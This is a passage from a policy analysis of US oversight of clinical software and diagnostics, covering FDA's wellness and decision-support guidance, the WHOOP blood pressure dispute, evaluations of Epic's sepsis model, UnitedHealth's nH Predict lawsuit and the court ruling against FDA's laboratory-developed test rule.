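| Basic inputs, but predicting an event in the next 24 hours | The doctor lacks time to review the basis for the prediction | A device that FDA intends to regulate |

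Congress did not exclude any of these three versions. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's summary, *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, states that the basic score can qualify as "non-device" software, but Faruq and Deoras list it as failing the criterion on recommendations. Its maker is relying on enforcement discretion. By contrast, a program that used a patient's cholesterol levels and demographics to list suitable drugs, and let the doctor review the basis for the list, would meet the statutory criteria and would not be a device.

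The example also leaves FDA's treatment of many predictions unclear. FDA will not enforce its rules against software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it will regulate a prediction for the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA has not said where between those time frames the cutoff is. The developer of a 30-day heart-risk score would have to ask the agency or release the software without knowing whether FDA will enforce its rules.

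### Wellness products

The healthy lifestyle exclusion covers only software. FDA's general wellness policy also covers hardware, so products with similar purposes can have different legal positions, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains. An app that encourages healthy habits without reference to disease is not a device, because Congress excluded it. FDA relies on enforcement discretion for physical products with the same purpose, and for both apps and physical products that promote a healthy lifestyle as a way to reduce the risk or impact of certain chronic diseases.

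The policy applies only to low-risk products. FDA does not consider a product low risk if it is invasive, is implanted, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls. Until 2026 it was unclear how this applied to wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose, and FDA took a strict position in a dispute with WHOOP, which makes fitness wristbands.

### The WHOOP dispute

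WHOOP's Blood Pressure Insights feature estimates users' blood pressure each morning. The user first calibrates it with an ordinary blood pressure cuff. The software then uses heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow during sleep, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. WHOOP said it trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings.

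WHOOP never sought FDA authorization for the feature. It told the agency that it did not intend the feature for diagnosis and that the healthy lifestyle exclusion applied. FDA rejected both arguments in July 2025 in *Warning Letter WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025), saying that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of disclaimers. FDA also cited a color-coded gauge that showed a target range, WHOOP's claim to deliver "medical-grade" insights, and evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor hypertension.

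FDA added that the product would not be low risk even if WHOOP intended it only for wellness. Someone with high blood pressure might get a falsely low reading and feel reassured. A doctor who then measured a high reading might blame it on the patient's nerves. The patient could go untreated, perhaps without noticing any symptoms, and later have a stroke or heart attack.

WHOOP refused to disable its blood pressure feature, according to Bloomberg's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). WHOOP's legal position had some support. Karow, a medical technology consultant, argues in *WHOOP, There It Is* that by FDA's logic a bathroom scale would be a medical device, since weight is inherently associated with obesity. FDA's best reply was that it had already cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labeling did not mention diagnosis. Karow also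 faults WHOOP for using the term "medical-grade" and for selling the feature in the same subscription tier as its FDA-cleared medical features.

The letter also conflicted with the government's own message about wearables. Less than a month earlier, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told a House committee that he wanted all Americans to use them. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) reports that he named WHOOP as an example.

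FDA reversed its position on January 6, 2026. Under its revised general wellness guidance, FDA may treat a noninvasive product that estimates blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose as a wellness product if the maker intends the readings only for wellness. The maker must not claim that the product diagnoses or treats disease, offer it as a substitute for an authorized device, or use it to guide medical decisions. The maker must validate readings that resemble those used in medicine, but its own testing can be enough.

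FDA's general wellness policy would cover a noninvasive wearable that estimates glucose to show the effects of food if the maker warns people with diabetes or prediabetes not to use it, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026). The policy would not cover a glucose monitor with tiny needles, even if its maker made only wellness claims.

In June 2026 FDA closed the WHOOP case. FDA's *Closeout Letter WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026) states that the agency "does not intend to enforce" device requirements for the feature, citing the new guidance and changes to the product and its labeling. FDA did not concede that the feature had never been a device. No court ruled on the "inherently associated" theory, so a future FDA could use it again.

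The new guidance does not remove the danger that FDA described in 2025. It lets a wellness product suggest seeing a health professional when a reading is outside the range for wellness use, although the product can't call the reading abnormal. That could help a user with a high reading, but someone with a falsely low reading would get no such suggestion. Karow sees little harm in people with hypertension checking a wristband, since they will probably seek proper testing if they see warning signs. This is plausible when the wristband is accurate, but FDA was concerned about people who see no warning signs because the reading is wrong.

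### FDA's reasons and its critics

FDA Commissioner Martin Makary announced both guidance documents at the Consumer Electronics Show. He argued that the agency needed to "adapt with the times" and that the changes would encourage innovation and investment, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026). He also told Fox News that FDA must still "guard against major safety concerns", as Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reports.

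In another interview, Makary said that companies could offer products without FDA regulation if they were "simply providing information". The statute does not exempt a product just because it only provides information, as the Supreme Court's ruling on the antibiotic discs in *Bacto-Unidisk* showed.

The new wellness policy may be fairer to small companies. Gonzalez and Newberger write that Apple, Garmin and Google have long sold watches with unregulated heart rate monitors, but that when smaller firms asked FDA about similar products, it told them those products were devices. The two also think FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software.

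But they question whether FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, particularly for risk scores and likely diagnoses that developers have not properly validated. They also criticize FDA for issuing both documents without first asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. FDA had published two drafts before the 2022 decision support guidance. The public can comment on any FDA guidance at any time, but doctors, patients and competitors had no formal chance to object before these policies took effect.

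FDA will also have difficulty learning whether the critics are right. Its enforcement discretion covers both premarket review and the requirements that apply after sale, so it does not intend to make these companies report injuries and malfunctions. If a risk score consistently underestimates the danger for some patients, FDA may not find out unless a doctor, a researcher or the company chooses to tell the agency.

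## What has happened where clinical software went unreviewed?

Hospitals have used prediction software for years without any agency reviewing it first, and researchers have since tested some of it. The fullest evidence concerns a sepsis alarm made by Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient record software to more than half of American hospitals. In sepsis, the body's severe response to an infection damages its organs, and about one in three patients who die in a hospital have it. A good alarm would be valuable because prompt treatment saves lives, but it is hard to build because early sepsis looks like many other illnesses.

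### How well Epic's sepsis model worked

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The model calculates a new risk score from the patient's record every 15 minutes, and a score above a chosen threshold triggers an alert. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although there was little independent evidence of its accuracy.

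In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They reviewed 38,455 hospitalizations at their own medical center, identified 2,552 patients with sepsis, and checked how the model had scored them.

Their main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic's information sheet listed an AUROC of at least 0.76, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

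With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Doctors gave 60% of the missed patients timely antibiotics anyway. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not treated them in time, the group an alarm is supposed to help. Even if the model alerted staff only once per patient, they would have to evaluate 15 patients to find one with sepsis. If they responded to every alert, they would have to evaluate 109 to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours.

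Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition was "imprecise". A model built on Epic's definition learns to predict when doctors will suspect sepsis, so it is of little use to a doctor who already suspects it.

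A second Michigan study, in 2024, tested this. The model's accuracy fell to 62% with only data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' own suspicions, and the first version did use antibiotics as an input.

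Epic's sepsis model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with more than 900,000 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. In a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where patients were sicker. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* suggests this may be because other serious conditions resemble sepsis.

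Epic released a clearly better second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on about 227,000 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

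A hospital also can't assume that the new version will work as well for its patients as it did elsewhere. The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients beforehand, and the study doesn't show how it performs without that step.

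Outside researchers found a serious weakness, and Epic addressed it in the next version. But the Michigan study came three years after the first release, and in August 2025 the company reported that more than 100 organizations were still using the original model.

### Did FDA have authority over the model?

The Michigan researchers attributed the model's rapid spread partly to "loose federal regulations". The evidence suggests that the FDA had authority over the model but did not use it.

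FDA has a Class II device category for software that helps predict or diagnose sepsis, and FDA's *510(k) Summary Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* places two products in it. FDA's decision support guidance has treated software for time-critical decisions as a device since 2022. Epic declined MedTech Dive's request for comment on that guidance.

There is no sign that Epic's model had FDA clearance. In *Strengthening the use of artificial intelligence within healthcare delivery organizations*, Sendak, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that hospitals routinely used sepsis software although no commercial product had clearance. They also found no public record of FDA acting against a hospital for using it. In May 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced the first clearance of a continuous AI sepsis monitor. Epic's model also scores patients continuously, so if the announcement is right, it had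 not been cleared by then. This is an inference from a competitor's press release, but it fits what Sendak and colleagues found.

Under FDA's reading of the law, the agency has authority over Epic's model, so the best-known failure of unreviewed medical AI is not a jurisdictional gap. Epic could dispute that reading because the statute does not mention urgency and FDA had published only a draft of its guidance when Epic released the model in 2018. But FDA could have asked Epic for evidence without a new law from Congress.

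The FDA may have had good reason to hesitate. If it had ordered hospitals to stop using uncleared sepsis software in 2022, they would have had no cleared product to replace it. Sendak and colleagues describe hospitals as having to choose between complying with the guidance and keeping a tool that might protect patients.

### Would review have made a difference?

Bayesian Health's clearance gives some idea of what FDA would have asked of Epic. The company tested its software on 7,732 hospital encounters, and doctors judged every case that a computer could not clearly rule out. It had set two targets in advance, which were to catch sepsis cases and to leave patients without sepsis unflagged, each at a rate whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 80%. The software met the second target but missed the first, catching 79.4% of sepsis cases with an interval that reached down to 74.2%.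 FDA cleared it anyway, based on "the totality of device performance".

| Tool | FDA clearance | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, version 1 | Apparently none | 60% | 7–14% |
| Epic, version 2 | Apparently none | 60% | 13–26% |
| Bayesian Health | 2026 | 79% | 19% |

Wong and colleagues chose the 60% figure to compare sites, and the 19% is calculated from counts in FDA's summary. The table doesn't show whether Bayesian's product is better than Epic's, because the two studies identified sepsis differently. Bayesian's product was also credited with flags up to 24 hours after sepsis began, while Wong and colleagues ignored scores after onset. The figures do show that software can pass FDA review even if most of its alarms are false.

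Review would still have given hospitals better information in 2018. FDA's public summary of the Bayesian device describes how the company tested the software, reports the missed target and lists groups of patients for whom it has not been validated, including children and women in labor. The company also has a plan for monitoring performance after sale. Epic's early customers, by contrast, had an information sheet from the seller.

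However, some unreviewed tools seem to have helped patients. Hospitals were using Bayesian's software years before regulators cleared it. In a 2022 study, patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in the hospital when a clinician acted on the software's alert in time, according to a company summary cited by MedTech Dive. This probably overstates the software's effect, since patients whose clinicians respond quickly may differ in other ways from patients whose clinicians don't.

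Epic (2021) cites better evidence for its model, an independent study in *Critical Care Medicine* that found patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes. The study was a randomized trial in an emergency department where the alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so some of the benefit may have come from the pharmacists. Epic also cites a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina. A model with a mediocre AUROC can help if its alerts prompt busy staff to reassess the few patients who need it.

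Devices that the FDA has authorized also fail. In a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* study, researchers linked 182 recalls to 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had authorized by late 2024. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. In *Analysis of devices authorized by the FDA for clinical decision support*, Lee, Moffett and colleagues question whether a framework that predates modern machine learning can ensure that such devices are safe and effective.

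Comparing those recalls with Epic's results can't show the effect of review, because no similar list exists for unreviewed software. The weaknesses of Epic's model became known because a university with the data and expertise chose to test it. Untested products may be better or worse. The 2021 study shows that hospitals were relying on a much weaker product than the seller had described, but it measured accuracy rather than deaths, so it doesn't show how many patients suffered as a result.

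### Do hospitals check the models themselves?

When no regulator reviews clinical software, hospitals are left to test it themselves. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, according to ASTP's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a survey report from the federal office that oversees health records technology. They most often used it to predict the course of an inpatient's illness. The fastest-growing uses were billing and scheduling, which device law mostly does not cover.

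Healthcare Dive reports that 82% of these hospitals said in the survey that they had checked models for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% said they had evaluated or monitored models after installation. But a hospital could report checking for accuracy without having checked every model, and ASTP found that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of theirs.

An earlier study in *Health Affairs*, using 2023 data, found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked accuracy on their own patients' data, as MedTech Dive reports. Fewer than half had checked for bias, according to McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*. The rise from 61% to 82% may partly reflect differences in the questions asked. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own accounts, and neither figure measures how thorough the checks were or whether a hospital stopped using a model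 that failed.

Local checking matters a great deal for a product like Epic's because its performance varies so much between sites. But checking takes money and staff, and Healthcare Dive suggests that hospitals with more of both are better placed to do it. Premarket review would at least spare each small hospital from doing all the work itself.

Some hospitals build their own models, and these can be very good. Wong and colleagues note that several other sepsis models have better reported results than Epic's, including COMPOSER, from the University of California San Diego, and Sepsis Watch, from Duke University. The builders know their patients and can change the software when it goes wrong. But the people who evaluate the model may be colleagues of the people who built it.

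The legal position of these models is less clear than that of Epic's. The device definition doesn't exempt hospitals that write their own software. But the requirement to submit a 510(k) applies to devices intended for commercial distribution, and a hospital that never sells its model can argue that it isn't distributing anything. Laboratories have made a similar argument about tests they design and perform themselves.

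### A disclosure rule that may not last

Since 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 has required some developers to tell hospitals what is in their predictive tools, whether or not FDA considers the tools devices. The federal health records office, now known as ASTP/ONC, issued the rule, though it has no power to review medical software. The office does run a certification program for electronic records, which it launched in 2010 to set standards for accuracy, security and data exchange (California Attorney General, 2026). It used HTI-1 to add AI disclosure to the conditions for certification.

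Under HTI-1, a developer that supplies a predictive tool as part of certified record software must give users a kind of "model card". Healthcare Dive reports that the card covers, among other things, how to use the tool, its known risks, inappropriate uses, and how the developer maintains and updates it. Developers had to comply from December 31, 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

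Singh had noticed at Michigan that vendors disclosed little about how their AI worked, and HTI-1 addresses that problem. But a developer can disclose poor results and keep its certification, because the rule sets no minimum accuracy. The rule also doesn't require a model card for a program that a hospital builds for itself, since no developer supplies that program as part of the certified records.

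The office has proposed abolishing the model card requirement. Its HTI-5 proposal would remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revise seven more, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). One of the seven revisions would "fully remove" the model card from the decision support criterion, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Public comment closed on February 27, 2026, and HTI-5 was still a proposal in August.

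The office argues that nobody has shown the cards to be clinically useful, and that removing them fits the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because developers had been under the requirement for only about a year, which is little time to measure its effect on patients. Still, busy clinicians may well ignore the cards, which would be most useful to the hospital committees that choose and test software.

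If the office adopts HTI-5, hospitals will have to bargain for this information. A large university hospital might get it from Epic, but a rural hospital probably couldn't.

### Algorithms that decide what insurers pay for

Software can also affect a patient's care without advising a doctor. UnitedHealth, the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans (private insurance that provides Medicare benefits), has used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need care after leaving the hospital. If the insurer stops paying for a nursing home on the predicted day, the patient may have to leave or pay the bill.

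An insurer's decision about coverage can affect a patient as much as a doctor's decision, but device law treats the software behind it differently. To regulate the program as a device, FDA would have to show that it is intended for diagnosis or treatment, and the insurer can reply that it uses the program to decide about payment. The Cures Act's exclusion for administrative software lists determining eligibility for health benefits and analyzing past claims to predict future use of care. That exclusion covers the administrative support of a "health care facility", and an insurer may not qualify as one, but it doesn't need the exclusion if its program never met the device definition.

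Medicare's rules do apply to the insurer's decision. In April 2023 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, including the treating doctor's recommendations. A physician or other suitable professional must review any denial made on medical grounds. In February 2024 the agency told insurers that an algorithm could assist them, but they couldn't end this kind of care based only on a predicted length of stay.

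These rules give patients a protection they lack with hospital software, but they don't require anyone to test the algorithm. They also depend on a reviewer who is free to disagree with it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the news site STAT that UnitedHealth managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. If that is right, employees had little room to depart from the prediction. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as a guide.

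Patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used an algorithm, nH Predict, to deny care that the patients' policies covered. A federal judge let two claims proceed, both based on the insurance contract, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports. UnitedHealth had told customers in its documents that its clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say the algorithm made them instead. The judge dismissed the other claims because the federal Medicare statute displaces them.

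The lawsuit has begun to uncover information that no regulator had required. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI in claims, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert evidence for a class action.

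In August UnitedHealth asked to add a new defense, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs claim that customers overpaid for insurance because of how UnitedHealth used the nH Predict algorithm. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that the company raised the defense more than a year too late. Even if the plaintiffs win, the court may never have to decide how accurate the algorithm is, because the surviving claims concern what UnitedHealth promised its customers.

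## Why did FDA fail to bring laboratory-developed tests under device law?

Clinical laboratories design many of the tests they run, much as some hospitals write their own prediction software. The laboratories have long argued that device law doesn't cover these tests. FDA disagreed, but for decades it chose not to enforce the law against most of them. When it tried to do so in 2024, the laboratories sued. In March 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA* that Congress had never given FDA the authority to regulate the tests as devices.

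### How a laboratory-developed test differs from a test kit

A laboratory that wants to offer a test can buy a kit. The manufacturer packages the chemicals and other components, writes the instructions and sells the same product to many laboratories. FDA has regulated such kits for decades, and nobody in the Texas case disputed its power to do so.

The laboratory can also design the test itself. It chooses the chemicals and instruments, many of which it buys from other companies, writes the procedure, and decides how to turn a measurement into a result. A doctor sends in a blood or tissue sample, and the laboratory's staff run the test and send back a report. The laboratory sells only the report, and a patient usually can't tell which kind of test produced it.

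Laboratories often develop their own tests because no suitable kit exists. Papagiannopoulos points out in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* that tests for the BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations, which indicate a higher risk of breast and ovarian cancer, came out of laboratories and later became standard care. A laboratory can also create a laboratory-developed test by altering a kit that FDA has cleared.

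When Congress created the device framework in 1976, laboratory-developed tests were mostly small local products. Specialists performed them by hand, often for patients in the same hospital, and FDA saw little reason to intervene. Now, according to FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024), large companies run many of these tests in large numbers in one laboratory, using samples from across the country, and increasingly rely on software to generate and interpret the results.

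FDA defined a laboratory-developed test as one that a single laboratory designs, manufactures and uses. It also believed that some companies were misusing the label by selling tests under that name when other organizations had done part of the work. FDA's leniency never covered certain tests for screening donated blood, tests for declared emergencies, or tests sold directly to consumers without meaningful involvement by a health professional.

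### What CLIA checks and what it leaves out

Every laboratory that tests human samples for clinical purposes needs a CLIA certificate from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). The director of a laboratory that develops complex tests must be a licensed physician or hold a relevant doctorate. Inspectors visit regularly, and the laboratory must show its proficiency on test samples several times a year.

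A laboratory that designs its own test must also establish the test's analytical validity, meaning that it reliably measures the substance it is supposed to measure. CMS asks about four properties:

- accuracy: the test gives correct results for the substance
- precision: repeated tests of one sample agree
- analytical sensitivity: the test seldom misses the substance when it is present
- analytical specificity: the test seldom reports the substance when it is absent

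CMS does not check clinical validity, which is how well a test result identifies or predicts a medical condition. FDA's *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), its main brief in the Texas case, illustrates this with a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. A laboratory could satisfy CLIA by detecting a certain protein flawlessly, even if the protein has no meaningful connection to Alzheimer's. If the protein were present in 40% of people with the disease and 40% of people without it, even a perfect measurement would not help a doctor diagnose the disease. The same problem arises if the protein does matter but the laboratory sets the wrong cutoff between "normal" and "abnormal."

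When FDA reviews a test kit, it examines clinical validity before patients receive results. It also considers whether the test works outside one particular laboratory.

The two agencies also handle problems differently. Under CLIA, each laboratory generally investigates the complaints it receives, while FDA collects reports from many manufacturers and looks for patterns. That is how FDA discovered that high-dose supplements of biotin, a vitamin, were making some tests inaccurate. Manufacturers redesigned the affected tests that FDA could find in its database. But laboratories don't have to list their own tests there, so FDA couldn't tell which of those had the same flaw, and it thinks some may still have it.

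### Three decades of unfinished attempts

FDA first stated its claim to authority over these tests in a 1992 draft compliance guide. It called them "home brew" tests and said they had to meet the same requirements as any other unapproved device. Laboratories objected immediately. FDA never finalized the guide and assured laboratories that it did "not intend to routinely exercise its authority" over their tests.

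Over the next few years FDA instead regulated some of the ingredients of these tests. A 1997 rule covered analyte-specific reagents, chemicals that a laboratory uses to detect a particular substance. In the preamble, FDA wrote that laboratories developing their own tests were acting as device manufacturers, but it still did not regulate the finished tests.

In September 2006 FDA tried a narrower approach, which is the one most relevant to AI. It published draft guidance on "in vitro diagnostic multivariate index assays", and revised the draft in July 2007. These tests measure several things at once, such as the activity of dozens of genes in a tumor, and an algorithm combines the measurements into one score, such as the chance that the cancer will return. FDA singled them out because a doctor who receives the score cannot work out or verify how the laboratory arrived at it. The Cures Act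 later used a similar idea when it required that doctors be able to review the basis for a software recommendation. FDA finalized neither version of the guidance, but if it had finalized and enforced the policy, it would have been reviewing diagnostic algorithms inside laboratories well before the current wave of medical AI.

Two failed bills would have given FDA a clearer role. A 2006 bill would have set up a special review for genetic tests, run jointly by FDA and CMS. A 2007 bill would have made laboratory-developed tests a distinct class of device with their own rules.

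FDA returned to the whole category of laboratory-developed tests in 2010, when it said it was reconsidering its policy. Its 2014 draft guidance would have phased in regulation over nine years. In 2016 the House Appropriations Committee told FDA to stop working on the guidance and to help Congress write a law instead. FDA announced in January 2017 that it would not finalize the draft, partly to give Congress time.

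In 2020 the general counsel's office at FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, questioned whether FDA had any authority over laboratory-developed tests. In a document known as the Charrow memo, the office argued that the tests were "clinical laboratory services" and not goods. The department adopted a policy based partly on the memo. Health Secretary Xavier Becerra withdrew that policy in November 2021, and FDA later dismissed the memo in court as the view of one official, but laboratories could still quote it as the work of the government's own lawyers.

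Congress meanwhile had two opposing bills and passed neither. The VALID Act would have created a new FDA-regulated category, "in vitro clinical tests", separate from drugs and devices. The VITAL Act would have treated the tests as professional services and left them to CMS. Members introduced VALID in 2020, 2021 and 2023, and VITAL in 2020 and 2021.

### What the 2024 rule would have done

In May 2024 FDA stopped waiting for Congress and amended its regulatory definition of in vitro diagnostic products to say that they are devices "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". In FDA's view, the statute had always covered laboratory-developed tests, and the rule ended the agency's policy of not enforcing the law.

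The change would have taken four years. Laboratories would have started reporting injuries and malfunctions in May 2025, and registration and labeling would have followed a year later. Premarket review would have begun in late 2027 for high-risk tests and in 2028 for the rest. FDA planned several exceptions:

- It would not have required premarket review of tests already on the market, unless the laboratory changed them significantly.
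- The same applied to tests that a health system's own laboratory developed for its patients when nothing else met their need.
- Tests that New York State had approved would also have skipped premarket review. New York checks clinical validity as well as analytical validity, as Gibson Dunn's *FDA Final Rule on Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024) notes.
- Tests of the kind common in 1976, which specialists perform by hand with legally marketed components, would have been free of all the requirements.

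These exceptions would have made the rule cheaper and less disruptive, but also less protective. FDA justified the rule with evidence about tests already in use, yet most of those tests would never have gone through premarket review. Laboratories would still have had to report injuries from them, so FDA could at least have learned of some of the bad tests.

### The evidence of harm and the laboratories' answer

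FDA had evidence that some laboratory tests were unreliable. It had case studies of tests that produced many false positives, which can lead to dangerous treatment, or many false negatives, which can leave a sick patient untreated. It also found tests that measured something with "no clear relevance" to the disease and others based on ideas that scientists had disproved. Published studies showed that different laboratories' tests for the same condition could vary widely. FDA's reviewers also saw serious problems in applications that laboratories submitted voluntarily or during emergencies.

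This evidence shows that bad tests reached patients, but not how common they were. FDA wrote that it did not mean that "every laboratory is manufacturing bad tests". The Association for Molecular Pathology, one of the plaintiffs, called the evidence low in quality. FDA could hardly have calculated a proper error rate, because no reliable inventory of the tests exists. The rule would have required laboratories to supply one, so the missing data weakened FDA's case but was also a reason to regulate.

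The laboratories replied that their tests already had oversight. The professional association ADLM joined a brief describing the tests as procedures that skilled staff carry out, subject to CLIA's validation requirements. The brief also argued that laboratories can develop and improve tests far faster than FDA could approve them. That speed benefits patients with a rare disease or a new infection. But CLIA validation concerns analytical performance, so it doesn't address FDA's point about the Alzheimer's test.

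According to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), a coalition of health organizations feared that the rule would burden laboratories, slow innovation and compromise care. FDA conceded that higher costs might raise prices and leave laboratories with less money to create or modify tests. The consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest supported the rule, arguing in *FDA finalizes much-needed rule to regulate laboratory-developed tests* that it closed a longstanding loophole and would protect patients from unreliable tests.

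FDA projected that the rule would cost a total of $12.57 billion to $78.99 billion over two decades. It expected the rule to affect about 79,000 existing tests from 1,181 laboratories at first, and about 10,000 new tests every year after that. Not all the new tests would have needed a premarket application, because many low-risk devices are exempt, but FDA would have had to review far more applications than before.

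FDA still estimated that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs. Its central estimates, annualized over 20 years, were $3.51 billion a year in benefits, mostly from avoiding harm to patients, and $1.29 billion a year in costs. But benefits could be as low as $0.99 billion a year and costs as high as $3.56 billion, so the costs could have exceeded the benefits.

### How the court read the device definition

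Judge Sean Jordan decided the case on whether Congress had given FDA the authority, not on this evidence. He began with the ordinary meaning of the definition of a device in section 201(h). He found that every item the definition names is a physical object, and he read its catch-all term, "article", the same way, citing earlier cases in which courts had taken the word to mean a material thing. He concluded that a laboratory-developed test is not a device because it is a service that trained professionals perform.

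FDA had argued that it wanted to regulate the "test system", not a service. The test system is the set of chemicals, instruments and other components that together produce a result. These are physical objects, and the definition of a device includes any "apparatus", which dictionaries define as a set of equipment for a particular purpose. FDA also cited the Supreme Court's broad reading of the Act in *Bacto-Unidisk*, the antibiotic disc case.

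Jordan answered that "test system" was FDA's own term and that it combined two different things. One was a packaged product, such as a COVID-19 test kit, and the other was an assortment of tools that laboratory staff use "in transient relationships to each other" to deliver a service. He compared laboratory staff to a radiologist, who needs an X-ray machine but provides a service by reading the image. He also argued that a heart operation doesn't become a device just because the surgeon uses instruments and sutures. He reasoned that if FDA were right, almost any medical procedure could count as manufacturing a device.

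FDA answers the surgery comparison by distinguishing between designing a test and performing it. The laboratory designs the test once, fixing the components, the instructions and the meaning of each result, and its staff follow that design for every sample. Since 1977 FDA's regulations have treated a company that sets a device's specifications as a manufacturer, even if someone else assembles it. This answer works well for high-volume tests, because a laboratory that runs thousands of samples tries to treat them all identically, while a surgeon adjusts to each patient. It works less well as a general rule, because a hospital may also have a detailed written protocol for an operation, with a fixed list of equipment. FDA would need to explain why that protocol doesn't create a device too.

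FDA also pointed to two odd results of the laboratories' position. FDA could regulate each chemical and instrument used in a test, but not the combination that produces the diagnosis. And a company that needed FDA's permission to sell a test kit to laboratories could avoid that requirement by opening its own laboratory, running the same test there and selling the results, even though this would not make the test more accurate. Jordan accepted this difference in treatment because he read the law as Congress's choice to regulate products and services separately.

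### Why the court treated CLIA as a separate system

Jordan found support for that reading in the order in which Congress passed its laws. It enacted the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938, a first laboratory statute in 1967, the device amendments in 1976 and CLIA in 1988. He concluded that Congress saw safe devices and accurate laboratory testing as "distinct problems requiring different regulatory solutions". A House report on the 1988 bill described the existing federal regulation of laboratories without mentioning FDA, and said the bill would create a "unified regulatory mechanism". If FDA could already regulate laboratory tests, Jordan wrote, CLIA would have been largely or entirely pointless.

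Discoveries in Health Policy (2024), a blog on diagnostics policy, summarizes a related argument from the laboratories' closing brief. CLIA allows laboratories to modify FDA-cleared kits, and the laboratories argued that it would be strange for one federal law to permit this while another made it illegal.

CLIA would still have a purpose if FDA regulated laboratory-developed tests as devices, because it also covers laboratories that only use manufacturers' kits. FDA has authority over those kits, and the two systems already operate together there, with FDA reviewing the product and CMS inspecting the laboratory. FDA relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz*, which requires courts to presume that two statutes on the same topic can coexist.

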